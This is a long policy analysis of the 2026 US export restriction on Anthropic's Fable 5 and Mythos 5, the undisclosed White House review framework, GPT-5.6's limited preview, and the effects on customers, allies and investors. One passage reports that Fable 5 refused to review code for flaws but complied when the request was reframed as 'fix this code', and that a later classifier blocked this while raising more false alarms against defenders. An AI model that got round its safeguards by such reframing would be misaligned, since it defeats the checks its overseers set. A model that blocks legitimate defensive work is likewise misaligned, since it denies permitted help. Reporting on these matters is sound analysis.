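A White House official then objected to reports that the administration had given OpenAI permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct but hard to reconcile with the previous two weeks, when the government had a say over individual customers and the Commerce Secretary wanted approval from every relevant agency.

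### The unpublished framework

The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported on 2 July that the administration was negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules on who could have access. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but did not disclose its contents. The executive order classifies the cyber test and its threshold, but not the framework. An official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

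The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. What the public knows of its contents comes mainly from people who were briefed on those meetings and spoke to Axios:

- A covered model is closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.
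- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

Officials learn more about what the public will get when they review a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to fix any problems they find. A developer that wants a final answer also has no single office to ask. This was already a problem with GPT-5.6.

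The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign militaries, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The exclusion makes more sense if officials thought open models were too weak to matter yet, or did not want to burden American developers competing with Chinese ones. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) shows that officials had not settled whether to include open models.

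The secrecy drew criticism from left and right. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours stronger federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes such rules, complained to Semafor of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor also reported that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

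*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan coalition asked the White House in September to publish the document. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine about it, starting with which models it covers.

It is hard to judge how the government has handled later releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell from a product launch whether the NSA had classed the model as covered, how long officials had it or what they asked for, unless the company or an official discloses this. BIS also does not publish its letters, so another developer could have received one and complied quietly, though OpenAI described the limits on GPT-5.6 as voluntary.

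### Britain's early access

The order leaves open whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that this was still unclear after the August briefings. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026) quotes the explanation, "because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

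Commerce would have struggled to base an order like this on the military-intelligence rule it had used in June, because Section 744.22 does not cover British services and a civilian testing body is not a military intelligence organisation. A request needs no such basis, and no procedure is needed to undo it. The administration had reversed this one by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give the institute models before release.

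The reversal allowed sharing with one institute for safety testing. Two days later, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other foreign governments. There is also no published list of foreign companies approved as trusted partners, so a European bank or telecommunications operator cannot look up whether it qualifies.

### Why companies agree

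Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the most direct evidence that companies comply for fear of an order. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who don't follow the executive order's process, and that companies are now aware of this, S&P Global reports. The law firm HSF Kramer had already concluded that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part.

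The threat of an order can persuade a developer to delay a launch even if the order is not certain to follow or legally sound. Suppose a developer can accept a delay of 13 days, as OpenAI did, or launch at once and risk an order that takes the model offline for 18 days, as happened to Anthropic. If every lost day does the same harm, accepting the delay does less expected harm only when the chance of an order exceeds 13/18, or about 72%. But a withdrawal also disrupts customers who have already built on the model. If a day of withdrawal does three times as much harm as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 13/54, or about 24%. A strong legal case against the order would help the developer only if a court acted within those 18 days.

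Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release, but this cooperation did not protect the company. A developer might conclude that early access offers little protection, or that protection depends on agreeing to requests when officials make them. The second conclusion would leave the government with more power than the order's text gives it.

The prospect of government business may also have motivated developers, but the evidence for this is less direct, and none of the accounts of the GPT-5.6 request mentions a contract. Three days after the executive order, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so developers on good terms with the government could gain a large customer. The law firm Steptoe thinks that participants may get faster procurement or less regulatory scrutiny, though the order promises neither.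 Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work had already shown that a developer could lose government business over a dispute. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that regulating through contracts creates "a huge amount of power" in the agency that negotiates them.

OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview because it was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and it hoped to help design a repeatable process for later models. It also had its own reasons to go slowly. It planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, and it wrote that uncertainty about the model's abilities had led it to plan a phased release. The government's request therefore did not cause the whole 13-day delay, and its main effect may have been to take away OpenAI's choice of customers.

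### Requests compared with orders

A BIS letter takes effect when it arrives, but a request works only if the company agrees, and an afternoon of calls on 12 June did not secure agreement. However, officials can make a request before a launch without finding legal grounds or working out whether hosted access is an export. With GPT-5.6, a request before launch meant that customers did not lose a model they were already using. Officials could also have sent Anthropic a letter before Fable 5 came out, but a request is much easier to prepare for a model that is still changing.

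The best argument for informal requests is their flexibility. By the time an agency has published a rule about a given level of capability and considered comments on it, developers may be well past that level. In the British episode, informality let officials correct a poor decision in about two weeks, but it also let them make that decision without first explaining it to anyone.

Supporters of the framework's secrecy cite national security and say the document will keep changing. National security is a convincing reason to keep the tests secret, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from them what the NSA considers dangerous and how well it can detect those dangers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". He seems right, since the GRU would learn almost nothing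 from a list of steps, deadlines and responsible offices, and the government can publish a new version whenever the framework changes.

Orders are not very open either, but once Bloomberg published Lutnick's first letter, lawyers could compare its wording with the regulation, and members of Congress could ask about its legal grounds. For the GPT-5.6 request, the public has only OpenAI's description, leaks from people who knew about the talks, and a White House statement that no permission was involved.

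#### Going to court

Legion LegalTech was able to sue eleven days after the June letter because there was a government decision to challenge. But ECRA exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. That leaves challengers mainly with constitutional claims and the argument, which Legion made, that the department exceeded its authority.

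A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had a harder time in court. It would first have had to prove that the government, not OpenAI, had excluded it, and the White House statement that release decisions rest with the companies would have counted against it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about official pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not trace the companies' decisions to the officials.

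OpenAI itself would have been in a better position to sue. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided the same year, the Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Kessler's remark about tools would be useful evidence of coercion if a court accepted that releasing a model is a form of speech. That question is unsettled, and a developer that complied to stay on good terms with the administration is unlikely to raise it. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a June post in which Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to bring such a case.

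#### Equal treatment

The request to OpenAI made the government look more even-handed, since Anthropic was no longer the only developer whose strongest model officials had held back. Still, OpenAI knew about the limit before it launched and could serve about 20 partners from the first day, whereas Anthropic had to take down models already in use. Anthropic's resistance on 12 June explains part of the difference. That is a reason to treat it differently, but no published standard includes it.

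Smaller developers have a different complaint. The three largest laboratories commented on the draft framework, while companies without an invitation had to learn about it from the press. Many smaller developers will probably escape review for now because their models are less advanced, but one that is about to cross the threshold may not know that its model is covered until officials call. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics warn that, without published criteria or an appeal process, the government can decide which companies reach the market and leave the others no legal recourse. Nothing in the GPT-5.6 episode shows that officials favoured one company over another for improper reasons, but a company that suspected this would have no criteria to cite and no written decision to appeal.

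## What the restriction cost customers, developers and allies

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off. Few customers could have come to depend on it by then, so the damage was limited and is hard to measure.

### Customers and products

IANS's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026) describes the withdrawn model as "deployed to millions of users". That figure must include many people who had access but had not yet tried it. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to the end of September, and the company had about 40 million smaller customers.

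Businesses could buy Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. They lost access to it through all of these channels but still had Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest of Anthropic's models. Programs that use Claude through the API specify a model by name, so most developers could get a product working again by changing that name, which left them roughly where they had been the week before.

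Anyone who had already rebuilt a product around Fable 5 lost more. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion LegalTech, the company that sued, said each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. However, its competitors had lost the model on the same evening.

Some customers probably responded by arranging a second supplier. The analyst firm Futurum advised in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* that companies whose daily operations depend on one closed provider now faced a "documented, non-hypothetical continuity risk". Companies that left Anthropic over the order are harder to find. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, but Sacra attributes this to Anthropic's launch of a competing legal product.

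### Security teams

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the order hurt the people who defend software. Mozilla's Firefox team used an Anthropic model to find 271 bugs, which it fixed in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects.

Those results came from the earlier Mythos Preview, which Lutnick did not restrict. They show how useful such models are to defenders, but not how much defenders lost in June. Many projects probably lost little in the short run. Developers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws, about 6%, and Krikorian himself writes that what they lack is the capacity to sort and repair them. A volunteer with a long list of unrepaired flaws doesn't urgently need a better way to find more. The order would have done more harm to teams that used the model to write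 and test repairs.

More than 80 security leaders, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless. They said it took tools from defenders without removing the risk, because comparable capability already existed elsewhere. Krikorian cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The two complaints partly conflict, since defenders could use the alternatives too. But a criminal can change models in an afternoon, while a bank's security team may need weeks to approve a new supplier, so a sudden withdrawal probably harms defenders more than attackers.

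Among the vetted partners who had Mythos 5, the foreign ones waited longer to regain access. The exemption of 26 June did not cover them, and after the controls ended Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government to restore their access, as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported. In the meantime, foreign partners already in the programme could use Mythos Preview.

Defenders still faced one obstacle after the order ended. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to review code for flaws but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", a request that defenders make every day. Anthropic's new classifier continued to block that technique after 1 July and also raised more false alarms.

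### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard, says that Anthropic described the June restrictions in its prospectus and warned of similar actions in future. Anthropic said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, even if the company eventually prevailed. Reuters had seen the prospectus more than three weeks before 26 October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public.

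Anthropic also warned, in reference to its February dispute with the Pentagon, that it "may experience material revenue losses". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports another warning about the dispute, that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Neither warning concerns the export order, though a customer worried about Anthropic's relations with Washington may not separate the order from the dispute.

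*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises warnings that new export controls could be imposed, last longer and cover more models. Anthropic also disclosed that its measures for complying with export law had not always worked, that third parties had got round them, and that it had voluntarily reported violations. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told investors that its safety positions might provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

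Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the listed risks don't show that customers left. The financial results are better evidence of whether they did.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | not given | loss of about $1.67 billion |
| Second (includes the order) | $11.56 billion | 144% | profit of $974 million |
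| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | loss of $567 million |

The figures for the first two quarters come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and those for the third come from Sacra. Only one of the three quarters was profitable, and Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days of it.

A rough calculation shows why the order has no visible effect on these figures. Anthropic took in an average of $127 million a day in the second quarter. Suppose that Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of its revenue during the 18 days, or about $229 million. At the prices Sacra lists for later versions, Opus costs 40% as much as Fable for the same amount of text. If all those customers did the same work on Opus instead, Anthropic would have lost 60% of that revenue, or about $137 million, which is a little over 1% of the quarter's total. Even if Fable 5 would have brought in half the revenue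 during those days, the loss would have been about 6% of the quarter's total, in a quarter when revenue more than doubled.

The slower growth in the third quarter has more obvious causes than a delayed effect of the order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to strong competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Opus models, and possibly a seasonal dip. He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable, where Anthropic had been keeping records of all traffic since before the order. Anthropic estimates that price cuts alone reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, several times the loss calculated above.

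Anthropic was more exposed to a longer or broader order. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and about 47% of its sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese wire report on the offering documents. If the foreign share was the same in mid-2026, a license requirement on every Claude model would have put about $42 million a day at risk. If Anthropic again had to shut out all customers because it couldn't identify the foreign ones, it would have lost three times as much. It would have needed its partners' records to identify the foreign customers behind nearly half its sales.

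Investors had to account for that possibility when valuing Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) drew attention to it four days after the letter. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated that the order had mainly reduced Anthropic's value in the bad outcomes. After the government lifted the order, the firm raised its pessimistic estimate of that value from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It also moved its central forecast for the share sale from December to November. Anthropic still filed for the offering in October.

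### How allied governments reacted

The sharpest reactions came from Europe. *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article by Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, collects many of them. Neither Christakis nor Rostoum quotes a minister from Britain, Canada, Japan or India. For those four countries, the effects of the order and the policies already in place are better evidence than anything said in June.

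#### The European Union

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the episode further illustrated Europe's need to strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers. He added that measures should not discriminate against partners. He did not announce a new policy, but the Commission had already launched InvestAI in February 2025. That initiative aims to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

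French politicians went much further. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament known for challenging the EU's data agreement with the United States, called the order a "kill switch". He said it disproved the claim that Washington would never cut off digital services to Europe. Jordan Bardella, who leads the far-right National Rally, urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony. Most of the politicians Christakis names were possible candidates for the French presidency. Their agreement shows that independence from American AI had become popular across the political spectrum, but none of them could commit the French government to buying anything.

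Europe had less access to the restricted technology than these reactions suggest. European officials were still pressing for wider access to Mythos that spring, and vetted defenders could already get a model for similar work from OpenAI. Most European customers therefore lost only Fable 5 and could still use the alternatives.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain's loss was unusual because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records. The EAR treat foreign government agencies as foreign persons, and Lutnick made no exception for them, so Anthropic would have needed a license to let the institute keep examining the model.

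American officials interfered with the institute's work again in September by asking developers to withhold new models until the officials had finished their own review. They relented the next month. British policy on home-grown AI predates both episodes. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 backed a new unit to build up British AI companies, and the government later gave the unit up to £500 million.

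#### Canada

DW reports that *The New York Times* called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's own employees in Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models. According to Christakis, a former American official told the newspaper that the policy was "absurd". The United States was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China while preventing Canadians in the United States from using a leading American model.

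In 2024, Canada announced up to C$2 billion for domestic computing capacity. It also has its own AI developer, Cohere, which lets businesses run its models on their own servers. A Canadian company alarmed by the June order could therefore buy from Cohere without waiting for its government to act, though it would have had to accept a weaker model.

#### Japan

Christakis says customers in Japan lost the models exactly as Americans did. In law, though, the letter treated Japan, a close US military ally, like the countries on the military-intelligence list. Japan's economy ministry had been subsidising computing power for Japanese model developers since early 2024 through its GENIAC programme.

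#### India

Two days after the letter, Kohli (2026), who heads an association of more than 75 startups, wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that India needed models trained, hosted and governed at home. She was giving a personal opinion. She described the Indian government as favouring AI and passing laws when the need was clear, and she thought that need had now arrived.

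She exaggerated the harm when she wrote that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that "simply disappeared", because hardly anyone could have done that in three days. Her argument about dependence would hold even if nobody had lost a day's work, because an Indian company could not know which model the US government might restrict next. The Indian government had acted on similar reasoning long before. It approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.25 billion, in March 2024, and a year later chose the startup Sarvam to build a large Indian model.

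All five programmes began at least 16 months before Lutnick's letter. Futurum also observed that buyers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa were already accelerating their shift to locally controlled AI, and that the order gave them fresh evidence. The order may have helped ministers defend such spending. Showing that it did more would require a budget or contract that changed after June and an official who cited the order as the reason.

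### The conflict with American export policy

The June order also conflicted with a Trump administration policy. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for exporting American chips, models, software and standards together to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" that sent those countries to America's rivals. David Sacks, who defended the order against Anthropic, was one of the three officials who signed the plan.

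An executive order issued the same day told the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include data centre hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Eleven months later, the department required a license to supply two of the country's best models to anyone abroad.

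The two policies are legally compatible, because the exports order requires every package to comply with export controls. An official could also compare the restriction to recalling a car with faulty brakes while still promoting cars in general, but a recall has published grounds and the customer gets the car back repaired. A foreign ministry that buys an American package commits itself for years to data centres and training, so it would want to know under what conditions it might lose the model. Neither of Lutnick's letters lifting the restrictions gave a standard for when that could happen.

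The Commerce Department could have reduced this conflict with little effort by notifying allied governments before or just after the letter. Christakis thinks the safety concern may have been legitimate, but faults the administration for not giving allies even this notice.

### Whether buyers will go elsewhere

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, explains that loose controls let adversaries acquire technology with military uses, while overly strict ones risk depriving a country's companies of sales that would have paid for their next generation of products. Buyers may also turn to other suppliers, whose products improve as a result. Those products may be inferior at first, but buyers will accept them if the alternative is nothing.

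He says this has happened before, with night-vision equipment, communications satellites, powerful computers, encryption and semiconductors. The United States began controlling commercial satellites as weapons in 1999 and did not relax the controls for most of them until 2014. During those years, a European manufacturer sold satellites built without American parts to customers who wanted to avoid the controls.

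Reinsch thinks people who want to "flood the zone" with American technology ignore how much of it would reach China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent, so Anthropic's new safeguards would not settle the matter. He advises innovating faster than the competition, which is sound but does little to help an official decide whether to restrict a particular model.

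His argument about revenue applies only weakly to the June restriction. He developed it for industries that earn a lot in China, whereas Anthropic already refused to sell there, and the loss from 18 days without Fable 5 was probably too small to affect its research. His argument about buyers is more plausible for AI than it was for satellites, because a customer can try a new model in an afternoon and no government can switch off a model with downloadable weights.

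#### The evidence from Chinese models

Many customers have adopted Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published in November 2026 by the cybersecurity news site The Record, describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. They consider this a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to strengthen American open models.

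The chairs say the trend exists because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good. Those reasons would apply even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. Two of the three examples also seem to predate the order. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra, and Moonshot had already reached K2.7 by the week of the order.

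The companies are also American, so the chairs' findings are poor evidence about foreign buyers. The order could still have affected the American companies, because Anthropic shut out its American customers too. A cautious American company had as much reason as a foreign one to want a model it could keep on its own servers. Some American hosting firms now offer Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to retain customers' data, which removes some of the usual objections to a Chinese model.

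Rostoum writes in her CEPA article that Chinese competitors gained ground from the order, but gives no adoption figures from before and after it. Krikorian notes that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, released strong models within days of the ban. The timing was good for both companies, but they are very unlikely to have built the models in response to a letter that arrived that Friday.

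Other figures suggest that some of the competition Anthropic faced after June came from American companies. In one week in August, one of OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 models ranked third by volume on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra links this to OpenAI's price cuts. By the end of September, customers who had bought from Anthropic a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. That average could hide the loss of some foreign customers, but it rules out a widespread loss of customers.

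No measurable shift can therefore be traced to the order so far. Only five months have passed, and large companies and governments often sign contracts for several years. If the order did change buyers' minds, the effect should appear first in new contracts outside the United States, in clauses that require a second supplier or a copy of the weights.

### Replies to the critics

Christakis argues that the order singled out foreigners only because export law works that way, not because Washington had aimed a kill switch at Europe. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they needed a legal instrument, and he argues that export control was the only one they could use immediately. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act lets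 the government direct what companies produce, so it is poorly suited to recalling a product. The United States also has no agency that can recall AI software, as it does for medicines.

The official's statement that Lutnick wanted the models offline supports this reading, as does the outcome for Fable 5, which Americans and foreigners lost and regained together. Mythos 5 is a partial exception, because American organisations regained access on 26 June and foreign partners did not. By the end of June, the government was giving Americans priority access to the strongest model, even if it had not set out to do so.

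A customer planning for the next interruption may not care much about the motive, since a hospital in Lyon would lose the model whether officials were aiming at Europe or at Anthropic. Christakis accepts this and writes that the dependence is real and that countries well beyond Europe share it. But he objects to the idea that Europe would be "better off without these models", because giving up one of the best tools for finding flaws would leave European banks and hospitals weaker, at least until they had something as good.

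Defenders of the order can also point out how short it was. A company that expects one 18-day interruption every three years would be without its preferred model about 1.6% of the time. If the home-grown alternative is noticeably worse, switching completely would mean worse results the rest of the time, so keeping a second model ready would make more sense. This reasoning fails for a service that cannot tolerate even a brief interruption, and it assumes that the next order will be as short as the last. On 12 June, nobody outside the government knew whether the restriction would last a week or a year.

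Finally, allies benefit when dangerous abilities stay out of the wrong hands. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic exposed in September mostly attacked organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. If an American order kept a much stronger model from such a group, Europeans would gain more than Americans, and losing Fable 5 for a few weeks would matter little by comparison. But in Anthropic's tests, weaker models that stayed on sale reproduced everything Amazon had drawn out of Fable 5, so allies lost a tool and probably got little protection in return. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, though a list of approved partners would have protected allies about as well and could have included their own banks and hospitals from the start.

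## Proposals for standing rules on model exports

Developers could not tell from Lutnick's letters or the requests to OpenAI what would get a model restricted or what would get the restriction lifted. Lawyers, think tanks, members of Congress and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed rules that might make this clear. Some proposals would keep export law but define the controlled item more precisely. Others would regulate a model's release to all customers, whatever their nationality.

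| Design | What it controls | Who decides | What a developer must do | Foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published control with thresholds | Any model that fits a published description | Commerce, if Defense and State agree | Check its models against the description and apply for licenses | Need licenses only if hosted access is an export |
| Weights alone | Files of weights above a threshold | BIS | Get a license before sending weights abroad or sharing them with foreign staff | Keep hosted access |
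| Country-based licensing | Exports to countries not on an exempt list | BIS, by choosing the list | Find out where customers are based | Allies are exempt; others need licenses |
| Graduated remedies | A model's release and safeguards | A new agency, subject to the courts | Submit to review and repair what it finds | Get the same treatment as Americans |

### A published control with thresholds

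Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, the agency could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List for items that no other entry describes. Every developer could then see the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the category. Commerce can add an item if Defense and State agree that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. According to Seidel, a trade lawyer, a listing lasts one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to another entry. To extend a listing beyond three years, the head of BIS must find that the extension serves national security or foreign policy. While an item is listed, officials are supposed to seek a shared control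 with other countries, write a longer-term control or conclude that the item needs none.

A 0Y521 listing doesn't have to contain a threshold, though. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of these listings, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to describe an item by model number or in broader terms, so BIS could have entered "Claude Fable 5". The 2012 rule also excludes these listings from BIS's ordinary appeals process, so Anthropic would have had a public notice but no easier way to contest it.

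BIS has already used the category for AI software. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) required a license to export certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* explains that the rule covered software specially designed to train a neural network for this work, and that BIS reviewed applications case by case. The rule only covered software that also had a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles and houses. These criteria let a company tell whether its product was covered. BIS kept extending the control, at least until January 2023, while the United States tried to get other countries to adopt it.

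A description of frontier models is harder to write. When BIS controlled model weights in January 2025, it treated the amount of computing used in training as a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer can count computing operations before launching a model. But the count is the same whether or not the safeguards work, so Amazon's finding would have made no difference under such a rule. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a computing threshold would have treated them identically.

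BIS could use a score on a test of hacking ability instead. The NSA already has a classified threshold of this kind, but a published control needs a test that developers can run themselves. Developers might then train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could read the test.

If a rule like this had been in force on 9 June, Anthropic would have known before the launch that it needed licenses, and OpenAI could have checked GPT-5.6 against the rule. If Commerce had written the rule on 12 June, Anthropic would have been little better off, because BIS can make such a listing effective on the day of publication, as it did in 2020. An exemption for Canada would have helped Legion LegalTech's developers. Case-by-case review would have given Anthropic a much better chance of getting licenses than the presumption of denial it faced.

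A 0Y521 listing would have left the dispute about hosted access unresolved, because such a listing requires a license only for an export. The Remote Access Security Act could resolve that dispute if it became law.

### A control on weights alone

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule is the only worked American example of a control on model weights. In June 2026, a similar control would have spared Anthropic's customers but left Amazon's bypass in place. Commerce would have had to address the bypass another way or accept Anthropic's view that it was minor.

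The burden would have fallen on Anthropic's staff, unless the rule exempted them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) estimates that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Fewer would need a license, because many are citizens or permanent residents. Still, a laboratory that had to keep even a tenth of its engineers away from the weights would struggle to train or repair its models.

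The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for American companies may also have mattered to some foreign customers. Amazon's cloud service has run Claude models in data centres in Europe and Japan, partly for customers who want their data to stay nearby. Putting model weights on those servers is an export, even though the customers never receive them. Without the exception, Anthropic would have had to serve these customers from the United States.

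A license requirement for exporting model weights targets the one transfer that nobody can reverse. Thieves would ignore the requirement, so the rule would protect against theft only if it also required developers to secure the weights.

Published weights are another gap. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security opposes blanket controls on open models, arguing that they would end open access by forcing developers to vet every user and would do little about misuse at home. It recommends judging open models one by one. Each model would have to be judged before publication, because there is nothing left to license once the weights are public.

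### Exemptions for allies

Export controls usually sort countries into groups. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on chips and weights had an exception for 18 allies and partners, as King & Spalding explains. The rule also let companies elsewhere build data centres if they met security conditions and stayed within quotas.

If Lutnick had required licenses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere except in those 18 countries, Britain's AI Security Institute could have kept testing Fable 5, and customers in Canada, Japan and most of western Europe would have kept their access. India was not among the 18, so Indian startups would have lost models that their competitors in London could still use.

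This design would probably have avoided the shutdown for Americans too. Anthropic already blocks countries by location and bars companies with Chinese or Russian owners, so it could have shortened its list of supported countries much faster than it could have checked its users' citizenship. But the design works only if the rule ignores the nationality of people inside the exempt countries. If an Indian engineer in California or a Brazilian student in Berlin needed a license, Anthropic would still have had to check citizenship.

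The drawback of exempting allies is diversion, since a GRU officer could still get access through a company in Berlin. Germany was one of the 18 allies. South Korea was another, and it is home to the telecommunications company whose access to Mythos had alarmed the White House, so the exemption would have covered the only customer officials are known to have objected to. Commerce could exempt allied countries while still requiring licenses for sales to named companies, as it does for many other goods.

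### Remedies short of a shutdown

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, would move the question out of export law. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent agency built on CAISI. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. Its response to a problem would depend on how serious it was:

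- For a narrow bypass, the developer would patch the model and monitor its use.
- If the model gave moderate help with misuse, the developer could keep offering it on conditions, such as narrower access and more detailed logs.
- A high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass would lead to temporary restrictions, controlled access and mandatory repairs.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies.

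Under Rasser's proposal, the agency would have 72 hours in an emergency to check the claim before imposing a temporary order, and would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Courts could review the result. Rasser responds to doubts about the 72-hour limit by describing the emergency review as "claim triage". The agency would already have pre-release test results, and would only need to find out whether a particular bypass worked and what it exposed.

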